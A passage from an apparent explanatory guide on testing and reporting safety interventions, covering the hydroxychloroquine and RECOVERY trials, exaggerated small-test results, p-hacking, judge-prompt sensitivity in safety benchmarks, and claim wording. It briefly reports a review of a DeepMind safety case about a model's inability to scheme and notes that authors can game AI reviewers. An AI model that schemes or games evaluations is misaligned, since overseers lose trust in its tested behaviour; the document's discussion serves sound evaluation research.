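All these totals assume that the trial gives the right answer and that the company can count the harms. In the original example, the trial would still beat unchecked release if it were right more than about 81% of the time, assuming it was equally likely to mislead whether the intervention works or backfires. Counting the harms may be the bigger problem. If the company heard about only one harm in 100, then over four weeks it would get about 20 reports from users without the intervention and either 10 (if it works) or 24 (if it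 backfires) from users with it, and chance could easily hide the difference.

The calculation also assumes that all harms are equally bad, that users don't affect one another, that the effect stays constant and that the company acts on the result at once. The 60% is a guess too, but any value between 2% and 91% leads to the same choice.

Another option is to release the intervention to everyone and check it after four weeks without a comparison arm. If that check were always right, the total would be 36,720, 440 lower than with the randomised trial. Randomising is therefore worthwhile here if it reduces the chance of a wrong verdict by more than about 2.4 percentage points. It usually will, because non-randomised estimates can be far off. But if harms suddenly fell from 1,000 a week to 500 and nothing else had changed, a before-and-after comparison would probably be good enough.

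### The hydroxychloroquine test

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether randomising is slow, as people in a hurry often assume. In 2020, doctors urgently needed a treatment, and some hoped that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, would work.

The early evidence came from Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*. They enrolled patients in southern France from early March to March 16 and published on March 20. Their hospital in Marseille offered hydroxychloroquine to its patients. The controls were patients at other hospitals and Marseille patients who refused the drug or couldn't take it. On the sixth day, tests found no virus in 14 of 20 treated patients (70%) and in 2 of 16 controls (12.5%). The paper recommended treating COVID-19 patients with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, an antibiotic.

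Twenty-six patients had started the drug, but the analysis left out six who stopped early: three went into intensive care, one died, one left hospital and one felt sick. Counting all six as failures would lower the treated group's success rate to 54%, so leaving them out doesn't explain most of the gap. A difference between laboratories might explain it. According to the retraction notice for *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, one of the paper's authors believed that Marseille had used a different virus test from Nice, or had interpreted it differently. Virus in the nose was also only a proxy for survival, which was what patients cared about.

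Use of hydroxychloroquine spread quickly. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) cite a review that found early treatment guidelines recommending it or its close relative chloroquine in China, France, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea. In one group of 1,376 patients admitted to hospital in New York City in March and April, 59% received hydroxychloroquine.

Horby and colleagues ran RECOVERY, a British trial that compared several possible treatments with usual care. Between March 25 and June 5, it randomly assigned 1,561 people to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 421 people in the hydroxychloroquine group (27.0%) and 790 in the usual-care group (25.0%) had died. The death rate with the drug was 1.09 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. The drug might have done slight harm or made no difference, but it was very unlikely to have reduced deaths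 by a worthwhile amount.

The non-randomised study took about two weeks and led to a bad recommendation, while RECOVERY's randomised comparison took just over ten weeks and largely settled the question for hospital patients. If the drug had cut deaths from 25% to 20%, giving it to the usual-care group as well during those weeks would have saved about 158 lives. But treating everyone would not have produced the answer any sooner. The New York study included about 810 treated patients, half as many as RECOVERY's drug arm, but doctors had chosen who got the drug. Some such observational studies reported a benefit and others didn't.

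RECOVERY's randomised data also helped when non-randomised evidence conflicted with them. On May 22, *The Lancet* published an observational study that raised fears about the drug's safety, and France's regulator stopped trials there from enrolling new patients. *Statement from the Chief Investigators* (Horby and Landray, 2020) reports that RECOVERY's independent monitoring committee reviewed deaths in the trial on May 23 and found "no cogent reason" to suspend recruitment. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that some of the *Lancet* study's authors retracted it in early June because they couldn't complete an independent audit of its data.

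### What made RECOVERY fast

Researchers planned the RECOVERY trial in two days, enrolled the first patient after nine days and had enrolled 10,000 patients after two months, according to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*, a German paper on health apps. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that more than 400 patients a day joined at the peak in April 2020.

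Much of this speed came from asking very little of busy hospitals. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s that required minimal work to enroll a patient. RECOVERY had simple entry criteria and used no placebos. Staff filled in one online follow-up form per patient, and national health records supplied much of the remaining data. Several drugs shared one control group. In 98 days, RECOVERY showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third (*The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials*).

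The monitoring committee looked at the results about every two weeks, but the researchers running the trial did not see them. On June 4, the committee advised the researchers to look at the hydroxychloroquine data. The next day, they stopped enrolling patients for that drug and announced the result, with follow-up complete for just over 80% of participants. Horby and Landray reported that 25.7% of patients had died with the drug and 23.5% without it. The final percentages in October were slightly higher, but the conclusion was the same.

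Randomising doesn't guarantee a quick answer. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century* argues that many COVID-19 trials had complicated protocols, measured stand-ins such as time to improvement, and were too small to give clear evidence about survival. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* describes a trial among patients at home. Regulators closed it early, and it had too few hospital admissions and deaths to show whether hydroxychloroquine prevented them.

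### From hospitals to software

A software company can copy most of what made the RECOVERY trial fast, and some of it is easier in software. The company can assign accounts to groups by account number, test several safeguards against one comparison group, and log behaviour automatically instead of asking doctors to fill in a form.

The comparison with RECOVERY is weaker for counting harm. Deaths are easy to identify and appear in national records, and about a quarter of the trial's patients died within 28 days. At that rate, a trial needs about 1,100 people per arm to detect a fall to 20%. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial would need about 470,000 users per arm to detect a halving of that rate, and many of the injuries would never appear in the company's logs.

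Dexamethasone is also the same drug it was in 2020, but a chatbot's maker may update it several times during a ten-week trial. RECOVERY's patients, or their representatives, gave written consent, and an independent committee watched over them. Software users often don't know they are in a trial, and the company running it may lose money if the safeguard works by reducing usage. The company can solve this conflict of interest by letting outsiders monitor the results, which needn't slow the trial.

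### Acting on weak evidence

RECOVERY had the support of a national health service, but researchers who study technology from outside the companies usually have much less. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, *Science*, 2025) argues that this outside research has fallen too far behind the products. According to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the paper describes a cycle in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

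Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence", which lowers the evidence of harm researchers need before they start testing remedies. Members of the public, affected communities or expert panels would set the threshold, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research and hid its own safety tests. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains their related idea of a public list of possible harms based on early reports. Researchers and companies would use the list to decide what to look into first, though a listing would not confirm a harm. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in.

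*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about law. If governments demand evidence before they require companies to be more transparent, they may never get the evidence, because the companies hold it.

On the other hand, a bad measure adopted on weak evidence may be hard to remove. Once everyone has it, there is no comparison group to show that it fails, and those who introduced it have a reason to defend it. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence may be ineffective or cause unintended harm. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called a UK social media ban for under-16s "a stronger step than the current evidence can support", partly because some vulnerable children find help online.

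The hydroxychloroquine case supports both sides of the argument. Weak evidence helped to spread a useless treatment, and the French paper proved hard to remove. In July 2020, its journal published a review which concluded that the results did not justify any conclusion, but left the paper in place (Retraction Watch, 2020). The paper was retracted only in December 2024, and five of its authors disagreed with the decision (Fortune, 2024). Official policy changed much faster. By the time Horby and colleagues published their full paper in October 2020, the American drug regulator had revoked its emergency authorisation for the drug, and the World Health Organization had stopped testing it in hospital patients.

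The calculation supports Orben and Matias on the harm caused by waiting. Over 52 weeks, withholding the intervention for a long study is worse than releasing it unchecked if the company is more than about 44% confident that it works. But the one-year horizon favors release. If the company is 60% confident, has only those two options, and would leave an unchecked measure in place for five years, releasing it leads to 202,800 expected harms and waiting 26 weeks for the right answer leads to 189,800. At that level of confidence, waiting is better if the measure would last more than about two years. Lock-in is therefore a good argument for waiting in the case of laws, which can last for decades, and a weaker one in the case of a filter that a company can quickly switch off.

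Neither side has a good reason to skip a quick trial where one is possible. If a promising early study raised the company's confidence from 60% to 80%, the four-week trial would still result in fewer harms than full release (32,080 versus 33,280). Weak evidence can therefore justify starting a trial, but it is seldom a good reason to skip one. This is consistent with the proposal in *Science*, which is mainly about when to begin testing. Orben herself co-leads a randomised trial of reducing social media use in Bradford, England.

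The disagreement is harder to resolve for measures that can't be randomly assigned, such as a national age limit. In BOLD's *What’s the recommended screen limit for young children*, Orben argues for acting earlier, being open about the uncertainty and continuing to gather evidence. An expiry date could make acting early safer. If a government introduced the measure at once and after 26 weeks kept it only if it worked, the expected total for the year would be 38,480, lower than for either waiting or never checking. But to tell whether the measure had worked once everyone had it, the government would need to have collected a baseline before the start or let some regions begin later.

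## Why early claims turn out too strong, and how to word them

A company that acts on early evidence will usually announce that evidence too. Early results tend to look better than later ones, even when nobody has cheated, because several common habits inflate the estimates.

### Small tests with striking results

Suppose an added instruction cuts harmful replies by two percentage points, from 10% to 8%, and many teams test it. Each team runs about 400 prompts per arm, with different prompts in each arm, so the standard error is two points. To get a statistically significant result, a team has to measure a fall of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, which is nearly twice the true effect. About 17% of the teams will do so, and the average fall they report will be about five points.

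The average across all the teams is still two points, so readers would get the right answer if every team published. If only the teams with significant results publish, the instruction will seem two and a half times as effective as it is.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It shrinks as the test gets larger.

| Prompts per arm | Chance of a significant result | Average fall reported when significant |
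|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17% | 5.0 points |
| 1,600 | 51% | 2.8 points |
| 3,200 | 80% | 2.2 points |

A team that believes the five-point figure will also make its re-test too small. It will calculate that it needs about 430 prompts per arm to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but a test of that size has only an 18% chance of detecting the real two-point fall. When the re-test finds nothing, people will conclude that the instruction doesn't work, although it does. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in drug trials.

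Medical trials probably often exaggerate effects. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated that the median power of 23,747 randomised trials was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. They attribute the low power to many treatments doing less than people hoped, rather than to poor planning.

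Research on software shows a similar pattern. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) looked at 431 statistical tests from 47 papers and found more extreme effects in smaller studies, probably because small studies without significant effects went unpublished. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), small test sets can severely exaggerate the differences between language models. Even in companies that never publish anything, choosing the "winners" of live product tests biases their estimated effects upwards (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026). A company that adds up the measured gains from every safeguard it kept will therefore expect more improvement than it gets.

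A stricter threshold can make the exaggeration worse, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out. If the teams with 400 prompts per arm needed a p-value below 0.005, only 3.5% would report a success, and their estimates would average 6.4 points. Estimates that pass the stricter threshold therefore need to be reduced more.

Van Zwet and colleagues propose such a discount, based on how many standard errors an estimate is from zero. Their formula would shrink an estimated five-point fall with a standard error of two points to about 3.4 points, but would shrink a result five standard errors from zero by only about 15%. Applying the formula to AI means guessing that safety interventions work about as well as the treatments in those trials.

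The exaggeration ratio has a similar weakness, because calculating it requires an estimate of the true effect. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025) criticises the original recommendation to calculate it routinely, and quotes Gelman as now seeing its value as rhetorical. The ratio is still a good reason to distrust a large effect from a small test.

### Many ways to analyse one test

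A team can also get a striking result by analysing the same data in several ways and reporting only the best result, which researchers call p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes how Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell University published popular findings about eating habits. The findings influenced public policy before investigators discovered that the laboratory had often reanalysed its data until it found a statistically significant result. Journals retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers.

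Tests of AI models offer even more choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, the model, the settings for generating replies, the number of retries, the method of reading the answer and the metric. With three reasonable options for each of these six, a team could run the same test in 729 ways. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that even honest researchers can reach wrong conclusions this way, because they have to choose a configuration, often without clear guidance on which is best.

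The wording of an AI judge's instructions can greatly change its scores. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one judge score them under 12 wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge called 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful under one wording and 37.5% of the same replies harmful under another.

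Scoring both arms with the same judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3 always had a larger share of replies judged harmful than GLM-5, but the gap ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. If these had been one model before and after safety training, a developer could have tripled the apparent benefit by choosing the wording that gave the largest gap. Zhang can't say which wording is most accurate, because no people scored the replies. For some models the wording made little difference, moving GPT-4.1's score by only 2.1 points. A developer should publish the exact instructions it gave the judge, and ideally the range of results under several wordings.

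Pre-registration works less well in AI safety testing than in a medical trial. A drug trial's results don't exist when the researchers register their plan, but a developer can run a test on an existing model, see the result and then register the analysis that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the full test in advance and running it on the next suitable model released.

They tried this on two questions where they knew there was no effect. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when the answer should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. Seven configurations produced a false effect on the previous model, but six of them did not produce it on the first eligible model released after registration. Across all 20 models they examined, about 73% of false effects disappeared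 on the next model.

Re-testing on the next model suits a developer in a hurry, who can announce a provisional result now and probably won't wait long for that model. But a real effect can also disappear if it depended on something particular to the old model. A failed re-test therefore shows that the claim doesn't extend to the new model, but not that anyone p-hacked the first result.

### Test cases that are too familiar or too easy

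Picking the best of 20 instructions by their scores on one set of prompts inflates the winner's score, so the final test needs prompts that nobody has tuned on. Even those prompts can be compromised if the model saw them in training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put 20% of a test's data into a model's training material. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. A developer who didn't know about the leak could easily mistake that gain for the effect of a better safeguard.

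They also reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, looking for nine common pitfalls, including leaked test data. Every paper had at least one. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, and in those cases the researchers could often have done no more than disclose them.

A test can also use only the cases that a safeguard handles best. Suppose the invented company's filter catches 98% of blatant messages about self-harm but only half of the indirect ones. If four in five real messages are indirect, the filter will catch about 60% of them (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 50%). A test made up of blatant messages would give a score of 98%, and adding more blatant messages would make that score more precise without correcting the error.

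A claim can also be too strong because a safeguard was tested in only one language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research showing that safeguards effective in English can work much worse in languages with little training data, and that AI evaluators have trouble with subtle, context-dependent harm. A company that has tested only in English should therefore limit its claim to English.

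### Generalising from one model

An intervention that works on one model may do little for another. *PRISM* (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to stop it from taking unsafe actions with software tools. The rate of unsafe actions fell by 7.65 percentage points in one model and 35.15 in another. For a third model, the tuning procedure selected an adjustment strength of zero, which left the model unchanged. A team that had tested only the second model might have claimed that the method reduces unsafe actions by about 35 percentage points in AI models generally. Even for one model, the measured fall ranged from about 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

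Model updates that don't change the model's name can add to the problem. Fucci, Bauer and Moyón (2025) tried to reproduce five software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and couldn't fully reproduce any of them (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*). Model updates are only one possible reason, but if a claim gives the exact version, the next team at least knows what to run.

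### Defences that failed when others tested them

Research on image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture, has a long record of failed safety claims. A change that a person would barely notice can make a classifier mistake a picture for something else. Researchers have proposed many defences against such changes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors said they worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of the nine relied on the same flawed effect, which interfered with the usual attacks without making the classifier much harder to fool. According to figures reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy in the new tests,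 and the seventh fell to 55%. Four of the six were originally proposed in combination with another method, and these figures are for the defence alone. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested another group of published defences, and most of them also failed.

Athalye and colleagues had described five warning signs of the flaw, and other researchers began treating a defence that showed none of them as free of it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can have the flaw without any of the signs. A checklist based on past failures is useful for finding known problems, but passing it is weak evidence that there are no new ones.

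Safeguards for language models also need re-testing, since Evertz and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks differed between versions of the same model.

The inventors of the image defences had tested them too, but people who want a defence to work have little reason to keep looking for flaws once it passes. Someone with a reason to find failures should therefore test a safeguard before its developer publishes claims about it. Navaie recommends at least one independent, hostile attempt to repeat any major safety result, with credit for people who find flaws. Such checks seem to be rare. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could still be as high as 28%.

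A developer with a few days left can get some of this benefit cheaply by giving the safeguard to colleagues from another team, explaining exactly how it works, and paying them a bonus for each failure they find. The developer should then state in the announcement who looked for failures, for how long, and what they found. Readers will trust a clean result more if three specialists spent a week looking than if one colleague spent an afternoon.

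### What an overclaim costs

An exaggerated claim about a safeguard can leave people less safe than they would be without it. Suppose parents who watch their children notice 30% of crises, and an alert claimed to catch 90% actually catches 20%. If parents trust the alert and stop watching, the share of crises caught falls from 30% to 20%. If they knew the true figure and kept watching, it would rise to 44%, assuming that the parents and the alert miss crises independently.

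Exaggeration can also lead a company to choose the wrong measure. Suppose one team reports a five-point fall for an instruction that achieves only two, and another team correctly reports a three-point fall for a filter. A company with time to install only one will choose the instruction. The company then gets one point less improvement than the filter would have given, and the team that reported honestly is passed over.

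Governments may also base rules on the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Office draws on peer-reviewed research when it sets standards. If a standard requires an instruction that barely works, every company has to spend time complying with it, and some will treat compliance as proof that their product is safe.

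A company can also get into legal trouble for claiming too much. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have evidence for the benefits they advertise. If a company advertises that its chatbot protects teenagers from self-harm, a test on written prompts would probably be poor evidence, because it doesn't measure what happens to teenagers.

Too much caution also does harm. If the company waits a year to report that an instruction works, other developers go a year without a safeguard they could have added in an afternoon. Vague wording can have the same effect. A statement that an instruction "may be associated with some improvement in certain contexts" is hard to prove wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to try the instruction. Most of the teams with 400 prompts per arm will find no significant effect. If they all conclude that the instruction is useless, a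 safeguard that prevents one in five harmful replies will be lost.

Navaie deals with this by requiring less of early work. In exploratory research, authors need only label their conjectures, list their main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The full requirements apply to claims that people will use to justify releasing a system or making policy. This seems right to us, because a false claim in an exploratory paper mostly wastes other researchers' time, while one used to justify a release can hurt users.

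### Wording the first statement

The company settled the model version, the people or prompts and the comparison before the test, and its first public statement should repeat all three. It should also give:

1. the effect, with its interval and the rates behind it
2. what the team didn't test
3. what result would overturn the claim
4. the date of the re-test

The statement should also separate the measurement from any judgement based on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. "The model refused 94% of these prompts" is descriptive, and anyone with the prompts, the model version and the scoring rules can check it. "The model is low risk" also depends on how much risk the speaker finds acceptable. A company can say both, but it should label the second as its own judgement.

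Headline claims need to be worded as carefully as the details, because many people read only the headlines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The abstract said "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discussed severe harm through scheming. But the main claim in the diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This left out "almost certainly" and "scheming", so someone who read only the diagram might think the claim also covered people misusing the model. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional and based on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's goals. They still objected that the evidence covered only specific models and a loosely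 defined internal use.

Suppose the invented company wants to announce its added instruction. In its paired test of 1,000 prompts, harmful replies fell from 10% to 8%. A marketer drafts the announcement, and a researcher rewrites it line by line.

| Draft | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Our chatbot now keeps teenagers safe at night." | "With an added instruction, version 2.1 of our chatbot gave fewer harmful replies to test prompts." | No teenagers took part in the test. |
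| "Harmful replies are down by a massive 20%." | "Harmful replies fell from 10% to 8% of 1,000 prompts, a fall of 2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.2)." | Readers need the starting rate and the uncertainty. |
| "Tests prove that our sleep advice works." | "We ran the same prompts with and without the instruction. We did not test an unrelated instruction of the same length, so the advice itself may explain only part of the fall." | The test had no sham arm. |
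| "It protects every young person, however they chat." | "All the prompts were single messages in English. We have not tested other languages or long conversations, or measured whether users slept more or felt better." | The draft covers people and situations that nobody tested. |
| "Parents can rely on it." | "We will withdraw this claim for any later version on which a re-test finds a fall of less than 1 point." | A claim that no result could overturn tells parents very little. |
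| "And it will only get better!" | "We will re-test with 1,000 new prompts on the first version released after today, or on version 2.1 if there is no new version by 1 March. We will publish the result by 15 March, whatever it is." | A promise to improve has no deadline. |

The rewritten version is longer and less exciting, but it gives another developer enough information to decide whether to try the instruction. It also avoids the ambiguity of the 65 to 80% figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 without the before and after rates.

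The company should consider the size of the re-test when choosing what result would overturn its claim. With 1,000 new prompts and a standard error of about 0.63 points, an instruction that really achieves a two-point fall will show a fall of less than one point about 6% of the time, and a useless instruction will show a fall of more than one point equally often. With only 100 prompts, each mistake would happen about 31% of the time, so the promise to withdraw the claim would mean much less.

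The company should also decide in advance what counts as a new version, or it could keep skipping versions until one gives a good result. In the registration template from Thomas and colleagues, the team writes a rule clear enough that an outsider could tell whether any new model qualifies. The team also states what share of unusable replies would make it abandon one model and move to the next.

### Correcting it

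Suppose the company releases version 2.2 in February and runs the re-test. Harmful replies fall only from 8.1% to 7.8%. The company then publishes this notice:

> **Correction, 12 March.** On 15 January we reported that an added instruction cut harmful replies from version 2.1 of our chatbot by 2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.2). When we repeated the test on version 2.2 with 1,000 new prompts, harmful replies fell by 0.3 points, from 8.1% to 7.8% (95% interval −0.9 to 1.5). This is below the 1-point limit we set in January, so we withdraw the claim for version 2.2. We do not know whether the instruction works less well on the new version or whether our first result was partly luck. We will run the new prompts on version 2.1 and report the result by 26 March. The instruction will stay on for now, because we have found no sign that it makes replies more harmful on average, but we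 advise against relying on it to protect your child. If you adopted it because of our January post, we recommend testing it on your own model.

The notice repeats the original figures, so readers can see what has changed without looking for the old post. It also avoids a second overclaim by not blaming the new version for the difference between the two results. They differ by 1.7 points, with an interval from about 0 to 3.4, so chance could explain most of the difference. Running the new prompts on version 2.1 will help settle this. If the fall is again about two points, the new version is the more likely explanation, and if it is close to zero, the January result was probably too high.

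People who saw the announcement may never see the correction, so the company should put the notice at the top of the original post and send it to the journalists, regulators and developers it knows have used the claim. Navaie also recommends a public channel for reporting errors and a stated policy for correcting them. If both exist before the first announcement, an outsider who finds a problem in February can report it then, without waiting for the company's re-test in March.

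## What preprints, peer review and outside checks add

The company's correction reached parents two months after the announcement. A sceptical outsider might have asked for a second set of prompts before the company released the January figure. The company could have found such an outsider in several ways, which differ in how long they take, who does the checking and what that person gets to see.

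| Route | Time | Who checks | What they look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company post | Same day | Colleagues | Whatever the company asks them to |
| System card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) | Usually out with the model | Colleagues, sometimes invited testers | Tests the developer selects |
| Preprint | A few days | The server's moderators | Whether it is a research paper on a suitable subject |
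| NeurIPS | About four months to a decision | Volunteer reviewers | The paper, sometimes the code |
| TMLR, a machine-learning journal | Two to three months | At least three reviewers and an editor | Whether the evidence supports the claims |
| Medical journal | Six months from preprint to publication for Mount Sinai's study of safety reminders | Reviewers and an editor | The paper and its statistics |
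| Registered report | Weeks or months before the test begins | Reviewers | The plan, and later whether the team followed it |
| Invited outside review | Days to months | People the developer chooses | Whatever the developer lets them see |

TMLR accepts submissions all year, so a team doesn't have to wait for a May deadline as it does with NeurIPS. TMLR tells its editors to assign the first reviewers within a week. According to *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, the median decision comes 45 days after the third review, against a stated window of 35 days, and one paper in ten waits more than 72 days. Those figures don't include the weeks that reviewers spend reading.

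In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the results exist, and the journal agrees to publish the results if the team follows the plan. Reviewers can still fix a badly chosen comparison arm at that stage, and the journal can't later reject the paper on the grounds that the intervention failed. The process can be quick. In 2020, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited reviewers to assess plans for COVID-19 studies at very short notice and aimed to finish the first round within a week.

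### How much peer review catches

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, it sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

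Reviewers judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct, so two committees can disagree about a paper without either having missed an error. A developer shouldn't treat acceptance or rejection as proof of whether a safeguard works.

Peer review may change papers less than people expect. Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared biomedical preprints from early in the pandemic with their later journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, and most of the changes left the main message intact. This could mean that the preprints were mostly sound or that reviewers missed their flaws. The comparison covered only preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020, so it left out those that reviewers had rejected or delayed, which were probably weaker.

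Some journals hurried too much. The one that published the French hydroxychloroquine paper in March 2020 accepted it a day after receiving it.

Peer review can miss faults in data that reviewers never see. In May 2020, a peer-reviewed *Lancet* study raised fears about hydroxychloroquine. It supposedly covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, using records from a small American company called Surgisphere. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published another paper using Surgisphere's data three weeks earlier. After publication, other scientists noticed that the *Lancet* study listed more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Both journals retracted their papers on June 4, 13 days after the *Lancet* study appeared, because Surgisphere wouldn't give auditors the full data.

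Readers took days to find what the reviewers had missed, working from the published summary. They could probably have settled the matter sooner if the data had been public.

### More papers than reviewers

In 2026, reviewers were also in short supply. Jessica Hullman, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, cites reports that ACL, a large conference on language technology, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest round of submissions, up from about 10,000 in the previous round. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 papers in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19. With three reviewers per paper, it needs about 79 reviews a day, up from about 25.

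ACL's organisers require authors who submit papers to review other people's. In ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the editors said they couldn't lighten this duty because they would find no volunteers to take on the work. They offered to waive the usual penalty for authors who preferred to withdraw their papers.

Journal submissions have also grown, most of all at small journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20% at those that had been getting more than 1,500. These figures are consistent with people sending low-effort, AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, but also with growing fields finding new outlets.

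Hullman describes how reviewer overload can make itself worse. Tired reviewers make less consistent decisions, which gives sloppy papers a better chance of being accepted by luck, so people submit more of them. TMLR has responded by limiting how many papers each author can submit.

Many reviewers now use AI models for help, and researchers disagree about what the models should be allowed to do. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts them for basic integrity checks, such as finding plagiarism, invented citations or missing code. She objects to tools that also rank papers by signs of quality such as pre-registration or replication, because authors would focus on those signs and neglect improvements that software can't easily detect, such as better theory or a better choice of what to measure.

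Baumann and colleagues, whom Hullman cites, don't want AI reviewers used until tests show that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks no reviewing tool will meet that standard, and asks toolmakers to state what they assume each signal indicates about a paper. The worry about gaming is well founded, because Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that authors can raise an AI reviewer's scores with little effort and without improving the science.

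That is a good reason not to let an AI reviewer alone decide which papers a conference accepts or whether a safeguard is ready. The risk is much smaller when a team privately asks a model to check its own draft for mistakes, because gaming the answer would mislead only the team.

### A chatbot trial that changed after posting

In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI posted *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on whether chatbots make people lonely. They had asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

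The preprint reported that, compared with text chatbots, voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, but that these advantages shrank with heavy use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Major news outlets covered the study within days, and some headlines linked ChatGPT to loneliness.

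The trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it. People having a bad month may have chatted more because of it, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that chatting caused the loneliness. Fang and colleagues also pointed out that everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

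The comparison between voice and text had a less obvious problem. The main analysis adjusted for daily use, but the type of chatbot affected use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the intervention changed can make randomised groups no longer comparable. Suppose half the people in each group have a bad month, become lonelier whichever chatbot they use, and chat for eight minutes a day. The other half don't become lonelier, and chat for four minutes a day with text or eight with voice. Among people who chat for eight minutes, everyone in the text group becomes lonelier, compared with only half of the voice group. Voice therefore seems to protect people from loneliness, even though half of each full group became lonelier.

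In October 2025, Fang and colleagues revised the preprint. The new abstract reports no significant effects of chatbot type or topic. It still reports a link between heavy use and worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned.

Between the two versions, a medical journal published a commentary on the trial. The commentary took only 36 days from submission to publication. It warned that lonely people may simply use chatbots more, and recommended a trial that randomises how much time people spend with them. It also noted that the people who could talk about anything were a muddled comparison group, because some of them talked about personal matters too.

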